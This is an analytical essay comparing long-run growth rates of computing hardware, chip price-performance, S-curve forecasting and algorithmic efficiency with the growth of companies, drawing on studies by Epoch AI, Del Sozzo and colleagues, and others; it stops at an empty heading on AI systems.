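# Long-run trends in computing power and software progress, compared with the growth of organisations

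## Growth rates and what they amount to over ten years

Computing power per dollar has risen at a high and fairly steady yearly rate for decades, and software has become more efficient as well. Organisations grow more slowly. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) covers the sales records of the world's thousand largest listed companies between 1950 and 2015. Median sales growth over ten-year spans was 4.9% a year after inflation.

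The contrast raises two questions. Can a forecaster project computing's yearly gains ten years ahead, and how confidently? And why don't organisations grow in the same way, when they reinvest their profits, learn from experience and buy the same computers as everyone else? Some writers put a good deal of weight on the comparison. The post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares organisations with the self-improving machines that others fear. Answering either question requires a common unit, because rates given as "37% a year", "doubling every two years" and "threefold each year" are hard to compare.

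### From a yearly rate to a ten-year factor

An exponential trend grows by the same factor in every equal period. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications. Exponential growth can be fast or slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, whose balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

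Two numbers express the speed. The compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would turn the first value into the last over the period. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. With $g$ for the yearly rate (0.37 for 37%) and $T$ for the doubling time in years, either one gives the growth over a decade:

$$\text{ten-year factor} = (1+g)^{10} = 2^{10/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

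An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a ten-year factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Factor after ten years | Where a rate of this size turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 14.5 years | 1.6 | Median sales growth of large companies |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | Fewer than one in twenty ten-year company records reach it |
| 37% | 2.2 years | 23 | Performance per dollar of NVIDIA's top chips |
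| 41% | 2 years | 32 | Moore's law: transistors on a chip double about every two years |
| 45% | 1.9 years | 41 | About 0.3% of ten-year company records exceed it |
| 200% (threefold) | 7.6 months | 59,049 | Close to one much-quoted trend in AI systems |

Ten-year growth factors differ much more than the annual rates do. Going from 20% to 45% a year slightly more than doubles the rate but multiplies the ten-year result by almost seven. At the fastest rates, the result is very sensitive to small changes. Shortening the doubling time from 7.6 months to 7, a change of under three weeks, raises the factor from 59,000 to about 145,000.

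Researchers with many data points usually fit a curve to all of them instead of comparing only the first and last. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* for the processors that do most of the world's AI computing. They fit the curve $\alpha e^{\beta t}$, where $t$ is the year, which gives a growth rate of $e^{\beta}-1$ per year and a doubling time of $\ln 2/\beta$ years.

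A growth rate fitted to a series can differ greatly from the rate implied by its end points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, report that the computing power of NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, grew "nearly a trillion-fold" from 1956 to 2017, and give the rate as 48.2% a year. But 48.2% compounded over 61 years gives about a 26-billion-fold rise, and a trillionfold rise would need 57% a year, so extrapolations from the two figures would differ widely. Perhaps the rate comes from a fitted line and the trillion from the end points; Thompson and colleagues do not explain the gap.

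### Efficiency, size and result

Much confusion about growth comes from measuring the growth rate of an efficiency, a size or a result and applying it to one of the others. An efficiency is a ratio, such as performance per dollar or output per worker. A size is an amount, such as revenue, the number of staff or the number of chips in a data centre. A result is how well a system does a task, such as playing chess or predicting tomorrow's temperature.

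Take efficiency first. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of NVIDIA's best chip of each year, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, rose by 68.7% a year between 2007 and 2025. Its launch price rose too, by 22.7% a year, partly because performance gains in these chips have generally come with higher prices and greater power use. Over ten years those rates compound to about 187 times the performance at nearly eight times the price. Performance per dollar therefore grew much more slowly than performance. Dividing the yearly factors, 1.687 by 1.227, gives a little over 37% a year. (The prices are in current dollars, so correcting for inflation would raise the figure somewhat.)

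Isolating one source of growth means dividing the total growth factor by the factors from other sources, rather than subtracting percentage rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks, isolates the contribution of better algorithms by dividing out a 30% annual fall in hardware costs for fixed performance. That fall is equivalent to a 43% annual gain in performance per dollar, since 1/0.7 is 1.43. Over ten years it compounds to a factor of 35, whereas mistaking it for a 30% gain would give 14.

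An organisation's computing power can grow rapidly while its staff does not. NOAA had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015, according to Thompson and colleagues. At their fitted rate, its computing power would have grown about 1,200-fold over those eighteen years. The agency needed faster machines for better forecasts, but it evidently did not need proportionally more people. A company's size is limited largely by the number of buyers. In February 2015 Elon Musk said he hoped to increase the carmaker Tesla's sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about 6 billion dollars. That would multiply sales by about 58, so customers would have to spend some 346 billion dollars a year.

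The largest gap is between growth in computing power and growth in results. Thompson and colleagues compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, exponential growth in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance. In chess, ten times the computing power went with 242 more points of Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players determines their expected score. In weather forecasting, ten times the computing power reduced the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. At 48.2% a year, computing power grows fiftyfold in a decade, enough to reduce that error by a little over half a degree.

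Any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate, so correlation alone would prove little here. Thompson and colleagues rely instead on experiments by practitioners, such as weather forecasters who let a model run for twice the permitted time to learn whether a faster computer would help. The mechanism is also clear in chess. If a player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. Each further turn takes ten times as much computing. Oil exploration is more complicated because companies drill the easy wells first. For BP, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a 43-point rise in the percentage of successful wells, but the success rate at constant computing fell by 14 points a year, so some of the extra computing only made up for worsening geology.

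Whether a result grows "linearly" depends partly on the unit. A lead of 242 Elo points means an expected score of about 80%, or odds of four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing adds that many points to a chess program's rating, which multiplies its odds against a given opponent by four. Both descriptions are correct, so chess skill has no single true growth rate.

The same caution applies to the "much-quoted trend" in the last row of the table. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns this into AI systems "over three times more capable each year", and by extrapolation "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The conversion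 from months to years is right, but the step from longer tasks to "more capable" is not justified, because capability has no agreed unit. An engineer who can see a year's project through handles tasks about 2,000 times as long as a trainee who manages an hour's work, and few employers would call the engineer 2,000 times as capable. The trend in task length is a real finding about what models can do, but it doesn't show how fast the economic value of that work grows, still less how fast the firms that sell it grow.

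### Exponential growth and S-curves

All the ten-year factors above assume that the rate holds. The usual alternative is an S-curve: growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

Here $y$ is the growing quantity, $k$ its initial growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. While $y$ is small compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The yearly increase is largest at the inflection point, where $y$ reaches half of $L$, and shrinks afterwards.

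Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially double every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of 10,000, and one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

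An observer whose measurements are accurate to within 5% cannot tell the columns apart at year 4. At year 6 the lowest column is 6% below pure doubling. This gap is larger than the measurement error, but the observer does not know that growth started at exactly 100% a year, and an exponential growing at 98% a year would fit every value in that column so far to within 3%. By year 14, that exponential would be fifteen times too high.

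Better instruments would help only if the observer also knew the shape of the slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues show that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate $k$ but almost none about the ceiling $L$, because the ceiling has hardly begun to affect growth. They construct a family of S-curves in which growth is perfectly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. For those curves, even infinitely many error-free measurements from the early stretch would leave the ceiling undetermined. In an easier test, they sampled five slightly noisy points before the inflection of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was already known. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because it assumed from the outset that the ceiling lay between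 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the right answer.

Fitted S-curves have their own bias, which is to level off too soon. The survey *Forecasting* (2020), which describes a study of 35,000 S-curve fits to simulated noisy data, warns that a fitted curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that larger measurement errors make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early fits tend to place the inflection close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They cite the long series of failed forecasts of a peak in world oil production, and a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

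There is now a similar dispute about AI progress. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's task lengths for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025, and obtained an inflection point of 6 June 2025. METR had fitted an exponential to such data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, which is nearly a perfect straight line on a logarithmic scale. The S-curve had a far smaller squared error, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the task lengths themselves, where the few longest tasks dominate the error, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms. An inflection less than six months before the last data point is also just what the bias described by Sandberg and colleagues would produce. The fit is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, but quite good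 evidence that an $R^2$ of 0.98 does not settle whether growth is exponential.

Their second model is more interesting because it offers a reason for the shape. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and its training to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They also prove, more generally, that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially while all the component technologies are at an early stage. The growth rate then falls each time one matures, and approaches zero after the last. Capability can therefore grow exponentially for a long time even if each technology follows an S-curve, provided that new technologies keep replacing those that have matured.

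Whether they will arrive is a question Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field. Sandberg and colleagues similarly advise using evidence other than the curve itself to estimate a ceiling. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and BP cannot strike oil in more than 100% of its wells. For computing hardware, that evidence would come from physics and the cost of factories, and for a company, from the size of its market.

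## How fast computing hardware has improved

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing hardware, is about the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip, not the chip's speed or price. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based it on a few years of data. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), he asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to minimise the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its packaging further, but a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the cost per component falls and then rises. In 1965 it was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

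In 1975 Moore revised the rate to a doubling about every two years. He attributed the earlier growth to larger chips, finer lines, and layouts that wasted less area. Layouts had little waste left to remove, so he expected that source of growth to run out while the other two continued. Separating the causes in this way is also useful for today's AI chips, because only some causes of growth can repeat.

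### Price-performance from hand calculation to the microchip

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured how much computation a dollar buys. The study runs from clerks doing arithmetic by hand, through mechanical calculators, punched-card machines and vacuum tubes, to microprocessors. Over that span, performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Progress was slow until around the Second World War, then sped up sharply.

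Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists a 2001 estimate by Nordhaus that instructions per second per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, or grew about 54% a year. The research group AI Impacts counted floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations on numbers with a fractional part) and found a tenfold gain every 7.7 years since 1940, or 35% a year. These estimates of past growth differ widely over a decade, with the first giving a gain of about 75 times and the second about 20 times.

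The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that computing power per dollar had grown faster than exponentially. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by their calculations per second per thousand dollars, and the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. He attributed this growth to new technologies taking over whenever old ones neared their limits. Relays replaced electromechanical parts, followed by vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The model of Ge and colleagues, in which successive S-curves add up to exponential growth, has the same structure.

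The acceleration did not last. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips first designed for drawing images that now do most AI computing. Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch quotes, estimated that the doubling time was one to two years until the mid-2000s and three to four years between about 2008 and 2018.

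### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

$$P \propto C\,V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the number of times it switches per second. Suppose that engineers divide every length and the voltage by the same factor $\kappa$. Capacitance then falls by $\kappa$, the square of the voltage falls by $\kappa^2$, and the smaller transistor can switch $\kappa$ times as fast. Power per transistor therefore falls by $\kappa^2$. But $\kappa^2$ times as many transistors now fit on the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. A typical new generation had $\kappa$ of about 1.4, which gave chip makers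 twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power.

This worked only as long as the voltage could fall. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor switches on. By the mid-2000s leakage used a large share of the power, and voltages stopped falling near one volt. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre. If designers give up the extra speed, heat per square millimetre still rises by 40%.

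Clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor runs through each second, rose rapidly until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. Intel's first Pentium, released in 1993, ran at 60 million cycles a second, and its fastest Pentium 4 of late 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, a 63-fold rise in under twelve years. Intel's fastest desktop chip of early 2023 reached 6 billion in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

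Chip makers instead used their extra transistors to put more processing units side by side. This helps only with programs that can split their work into parts that run at the same time. Ordinary office software mostly can't, but the core of AI computing is multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks up into many independent calculations and so suits GPUs very well.

### NVIDIA's chips since 2007

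The best measurements of the result come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose dataset covers 102 NVIDIA GPUs for data centres. The rates in the previous section were for the best chip of each year. Across the whole range they are somewhat lower:

| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 40.8% |
| 32-bit performance | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 31.3% |
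| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 7.8% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years | – |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years | – |

Bits are the binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, and AI systems tolerate inexact arithmetic well. Memory bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the processor.

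Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed at which they can fetch data from memory. The amount of 16-bit arithmetic a chip can do for each byte it fetches has grown by 32.5% a year, or 17-fold over a decade. Programs that constantly need new data therefore leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, a problem engineers call the memory wall. This trend may have begun to change recently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a new index of how well hardware runs AI models, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that the newest chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

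Performance per watt has grown faster than performance per dollar, because prices have risen faster than power use. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that performance per watt in 16-bit arithmetic has grown 55.4% a year for the best chip of each year. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives a lower figure for leading chips from several makers. Each chip's total power use has still risen, from 171 watts for NVIDIA's best chip of 2007 to 1,100 watts for its best chip of 2025. Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster in the late 1990s than NVIDIA's best chips have since, without the same rise in price and power use.

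All these performance figures are theoretical peaks. NVIDIA calculates them at a boosted clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. This distorts growth rates less than levels, because an exaggeration of the same proportion every year cancels out, but that proportion may have changed.

### Why estimates of price-performance differ

Estimates of the yearly gain in performance per dollar run from about 30% to 49%. Over ten years the difference is almost fourfold.

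| Estimate | Chips | Number format | Yearly gain per dollar | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 32-bit | 33% | 17 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI chips from many makers | 16-bit and 32-bit | 30% | 14 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | 32-bit | 31% | 15 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | 16-bit | 41% | 31 |
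| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | AI chips sold, weighted by spending | Adjusted for bits | 49% | 54 |

At 32 bits the studies agree closely, and a fourth estimate, by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, is similar. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Baily's group found the price of a given amount of 32-bit performance fell by about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% annual gain in performance per dollar. The Baily data mix gaming cards with datacenter chips, and show performance growing by 23% a year and prices falling by 1%. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance grew by 51% a year and prices rose by 15%. The two groups studied very different products, but the differences in performance and price nearly cancel, so their estimates of the gain per dollar are similar.

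The estimates stop agreeing at 16 bits, mainly because researchers treat tensor cores differently. Tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, are units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated 62%. Epoch, where Rahman works, fits separate trends for ordinary units and tensor cores, so its growth rate excludes the jump from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two, arguing that both compete for the same space on a chip. They also leave out other makers' chips, which Epoch's trend gives the same weight as NVIDIA's even though few customers use them.

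Both choices are defensible. Pooling describes what buyers of NVIDIA's chips actually gained, but it is risky for forecasting because hardware support for 16-bit numbers, and then tensor cores, raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold within a few years. Spread over the eighteen years from 2007 to 2025, a tenfold step adds about 14% a year. Removing it from the 68.7% trend for the best chips leaves about 48%. Similarly, the separate trends in Epoch AI's hardware database show that raw operations per second rose by only about 20% a year, and the rest of the improvement came from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

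Estimates of performance per dollar also differ in how they treat prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices in current dollars, and had to drop about a third of their chips because large customers negotiate privately and no reliable price was available. Epoch AI's older estimate, about 37% a year for leading hardware, uses the price of an eight-GPU server divided by eight and adjusted for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found about 37% for the best chips, but the match is partly luck because the two groups counted costs so differently. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) also adjusts for inflation, but it measures 32-bit performance. It may therefore understate what chips deliver in AI training, which mostly uses numbers with fewer bits.

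The current figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) is 49% a year. It replaces the list of chips on offer with the chips that customers bought. Epoch AI adds up the performance of all units sold in a quarter, for 24 kinds of chip, and divides by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore scores no gain. (The adjustment is not perfect. NVIDIA's B300 does 4-bit operations 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, so it scores over 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8.)

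This is probably the best measure of what a dollar buys, but it covers only twelve quarters and one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as customers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Epoch's 90% interval for annual growth, 36% to 66%, implies a gain of 22-fold to 159-fold over ten years. Between the first and last quarters, price-performance rose from 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, which is about 40% a year and slower than the fitted line. However, Epoch's comparison of NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 with the GB300 of 2025 shows a 37-fold gain per dollar, or 49% a year over nine years.

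A price also includes the seller's profit. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, according to Epoch's figures. But Epoch prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturers, while NVIDIA's price includes a large margin. If competition cut that margin, price-performance would make a one-time jump without any technical progress. So far, nearly all the gain has come from new designs rather than falling prices for existing chips. By Epoch's figures, the price of NVIDIA's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation.

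The records covering fifteen years or more are a better basis for a ten-year projection than three years of sales data. They support an estimate of 30% to 40% a year.

### Transistor counts fall behind

AI chips have progressed rapidly, but Moore's law is "definitely slowing" for the central processing units (CPUs) that run ordinary software, according to Jonathan Koomey's *What's next for computing?* (2026). Koomey, an energy and computing researcher, plotted the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 beside a line that doubles every two years. Over those fifty years the line doubles 25 times, a rise of about 34-million-fold.

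His graph takes the geometric mean of each year's CPUs, so it describes typical chips rather than the largest ones, and a shift towards smaller products could lower the average. It also fits one regression line to the whole half-century, so it can show that growth was slower than Moore's on average but not when it slowed. The data come from a processor database that Koomey's firm has been building with MIT. Koomey expected its official release at a supercomputing conference in November 2026. The release was already more than a year late, as MIT's website for the database had given the launch date as "Late 2024 to Early 2025".

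NVIDIA's own specifications also show that transistor counts per die, the piece of silicon cut from a wafer, have grown more slowly than Moore's law, which predicts a doubling every two years. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on a single die. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, split equally between two dies in one package. The count per die therefore doubled every 2.9 years, while the count per package doubled every 2.1 years. A single die would have needed about 245 billion transistors to keep pace with Moore's law.

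### What now supplies the gains

With transistor counts growing more slowly, chip designers have had to find performance elsewhere. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a useful example because it includes every trick at once. In 2024 NVIDIA claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit with 4-bit arithmetic. It also counts a speed-up that only some data permit. Dividing the claim into factors shows how much each source contributed:

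| Source | Factor, 2016 to 2024 | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | At most two further halvings |
| Skipping zeros in the data | 2 | Little |
| Two dies in one package | 2 | Some, at higher cost and power |
| More transistors per die | 6.8 | Yes, but slowing |
| More operations per transistor | About 10 | Mostly a single step |

The last factor is what remains after dividing out the others, so it absorbs any errors in them.

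**Shorter numbers** have the clearest limit, because a number cannot have less than one bit. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 4 bits to one would make hardware about four times faster, but AI models lose accuracy well before that point. Software can reduce the loss by rescaling numbers to fit the shorter format, though this takes extra computation and must be tailored to the data. Skipping zeros is similarly limited. NVIDIA's hardware doubles its speed if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, and many models do not meet that condition.

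Specialised units account for most of the tenfold gain per transistor. An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds a third in each clock cycle. The first tensor cores did 64 of these operations per cycle, by multiplying two four-by-four blocks of numbers and adding a third block. Designers can still improve these units, but they can't repeat the gain from moving matrix multiplication from general-purpose cores to specialised ones.

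Specialisation has also made some chips slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists have traditionally used for precise simulations. NVIDIA's performance in this format has fallen since the H100 of 2022 because the company gave the space on its chips to AI. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic. A single figure for computing progress hides this decline.

Lithography machines, which project a circuit's pattern onto the silicon, limit the size of a die. They can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already occupied 814, so NVIDIA joined two dies to make a larger chip. It had also sold cards with two dies in the 2010s, but the connection between the dies was much slower. In March 2025 it announced plans for a product with four dies, due in 2027. Adding dies can keep raising the performance of a package, but it does little for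 performance per dollar, since the customer pays for all the silicon. The main benefits are faster communication and the use of smaller dies, which have fewer defects.

Stacking works better for memory than for processors. NVIDIA's datacenter chips have used stacked memory since 2016, and over the following years its bandwidth grew by 26.8% a year, about twice the rate of the older flat kind. A stack of processors is harder to cool because heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones.

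If every source of growth except transistors per die had stopped in 2016, performance would have grown by about 27% a year instead of 138%. Some of that 27% came from larger dies, and die size has now reached its limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, and the factors above support their doubt. Designers may well find new improvements, as they have before, but a forecast of continued growth at 62% a year assumes that they will find equally large ones at the same pace.

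### Roadmaps and the room that physics leaves

Manufacturers expect transistors to keep improving, but slowly. In April 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, announced a process called A14 for production in 2028. TSMC says A14 will use up to 30% less power at the same speed than its N2 process, which entered production in late 2025, and fit at least 20% more logic into the same area. Spread over about three years, that is up to 13% a year in energy efficiency and at least 6% in density. Moore's law would require 41% a year in density if the chip stayed the same size. The industry's joint plan, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, projects that ordinary shrinking will end around 2030. After that, increases in density would come mainly from stacking transistors.

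Transistors have more room to shrink than the names of these processes suggest. Nothing in a "2-nanometre" chip has to measure 2 nanometres, and neighbouring gates (the parts of transistors that switch the current) are still more than 40 nanometres apart. Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so the spacing between gates is still many atoms wide. But a gate much shorter than about 10 nanometres loses control of the current beneath it. Thinner wires also have more resistance, so moving data takes a growing share of the energy.

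Energy efficiency is perhaps the better guide to how much further hardware can improve, since a chip can use only as much power as its owner can supply and remove as heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. They made a rough estimate that CMOS chips, the standard kind of silicon logic, could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. Chips would reach that limit in 16 years, or by about 2039, at Rahman's rate of 40% a year, and in 12 years, or by about 2035, at the 55% of Del Sozzo and colleagues. A ten-year projection from 2026 would therefore stay within the limit at the slower rate but reach it at the faster one.

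That ceiling applies to silicon transistors, and the laws of physics allow far more. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Rahman gives the H100's efficiency as up to 1.4 trillion FLOP per second per watt. Each 16-bit operation therefore uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers needs only some thousands of logic gates, so the H100 still uses roughly a hundred thousand times the minimum energy. Landauer's minimum applies only to computers that erase information, so reversible circuits, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle go below it, though nobody yet makes them at scale.

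## How fast software and algorithms have improved

Algorithmic progress, also called software progress, is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed result. It is distinct from hardware progress, which increases the number of operations a dollar buys. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a result, find the least computation used to reach it in an earlier year and in a later year, and divide the earlier amount by the later one.

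Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their fixed result was the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. They counted training compute, the total computation that goes into training a model. By 2019 the most efficient network matched AlexNet with one forty-fourth of its training compute. With $F$ for training compute, the yearly gain was

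$$\left(\frac{F_{2012}}{F_{2019}}\right)^{1/7} = 44^{1/7} \approx 1.72$$

or 72%. The computation needed halved about every 15 months, and ten years at that rate would give a gain of about 220-fold.

Researchers often multiply physical computation by the efficiency gain to get effective compute. By this measure, a laboratory that used as much computation in 2019 as AlexNet did in 2012 had 44 times AlexNet's effective compute. But Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation a 2019 method needed to match a 2012 result, not how much more a 2012 method would have needed to match the best results of 2019. These two ratios are equal only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which is probably not true for AI systems.

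### Conventional algorithms

Conventional software offers the cleanest comparisons because old programs still run on new machines. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace surveyed logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the risks of AI. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that most came in small steps. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and faster hardware seemed to explain around half of that. Grace warned that some of her cases had drawn attention because they had improved so much. Her six domains may therefore overstate algorithmic progress in general.

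The most famous case is linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when all costs and limits are proportional to quantities. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the American president's science advisers, cites an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

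The 82-year figure is an estimate based on tests by Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the company behind the CPLEX solver, who ran old and new versions of the program on the same machine. The 1988 version needed about 30 days and the 2003 version about a minute, making the newer version about 43,000 times faster. Multiplying the 30 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower processors of 1988, gives 82 years.

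The 43,000-fold gain therefore applies to one problem and one company's software. Over a large collection of problems, Bixby reported a gain of about 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004. The gain was equivalent to 104% a year on the single problem and 66% a year on the collection. Over a decade, those rates compound to 1,200-fold and 160-fold.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and more than a thousand papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, rather than hand-picking cases. A family is all the known methods for one problem. About half of the families had hardly improved. On problems with a million items, 30% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and with a billion items 43% had. The median family improved by 15% a year at the smaller size and 28% at the larger.

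The gain from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the problem, because the better algorithm changes how quickly the work grows with size. One example is finding the run of consecutive entries in a list of $n$ numbers that has the largest sum. The simplest method adds up every possible run, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. The best method takes about $n$ steps, so it is faster by a factor of about $n^2$, which is a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. No method can take fewer than about $n$ steps, because any program has to read the whole list at least once.

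Sherry and Thompson's survey gives little support to the idea that algorithms in general improve exponentially. Within a family of algorithms, the theoretical number of steps stays flat for years, drops when someone publishes a better method, and sometimes reaches a proven minimum. These counts leave out constant factors, which can matter a good deal in practice.

### Estimates for AI systems

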